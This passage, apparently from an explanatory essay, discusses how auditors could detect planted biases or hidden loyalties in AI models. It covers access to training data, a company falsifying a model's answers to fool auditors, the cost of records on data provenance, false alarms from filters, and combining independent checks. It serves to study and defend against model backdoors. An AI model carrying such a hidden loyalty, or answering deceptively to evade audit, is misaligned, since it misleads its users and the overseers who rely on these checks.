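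Most of this objection applies to public disclosure rather than to an auditor's access. An auditor could read all 200,000 of Halden's reviews and publish only the two percentages. To prevent leaks, the companies and evaluators have discussed having staff observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at a rival at the same time. These precautions are reasonable as long as the observers can't interfere.

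They don't settle every dispute, because the information an auditor needs to explain a risk can be information the company considers valuable. Goyal and colleagues suggest that a company that refuses access to a model's internals could offer more queries or computing power instead. Their results suggest that this would work for measuring a bias, but not for catching a company that falsifies its answers. Extra queries also wouldn't recover the 190,000 rejected reviews.

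These checks vary so much in cost that it makes little sense to accept or reject them as a package. Records of authorship and selection for fine-tuning data cost almost nothing, and fine-tuning gives a builder the most precise control. Complete records of a large pretraining run are expensive, though Davidson expects that AI systems capable enough to make a hidden loyalty catastrophic could also do much of the engineering needed to track the data. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives will be enough, so they want both publicly funded research and security standards that government buyers can ask for.

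False alarms are a more serious objection than either of these. Banerjee and Aarne point out that many filters that do well in controlled tests become impractical on a huge dataset because they discard too much harmless text. A reviewer can keep the flagged text but must spend time on each alarm, and a false one may damage an innocent company's reputation.

The best reply is to require different kinds of check to agree. Suppose that 5% of models have a planted bias, and that a check flags half of those and 5% of the clean ones. One flag raises the chance of a planted bias from 5% to about 34%, which justifies a closer look but not an accusation. If a second, equally good check with independent errors also flags the model, the chance rises to about 84%. Real checks will share some of their errors. A swap test examines the model and a comparison with the rejected reviews examines the data,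 so they share fewer errors than two swap tests would.
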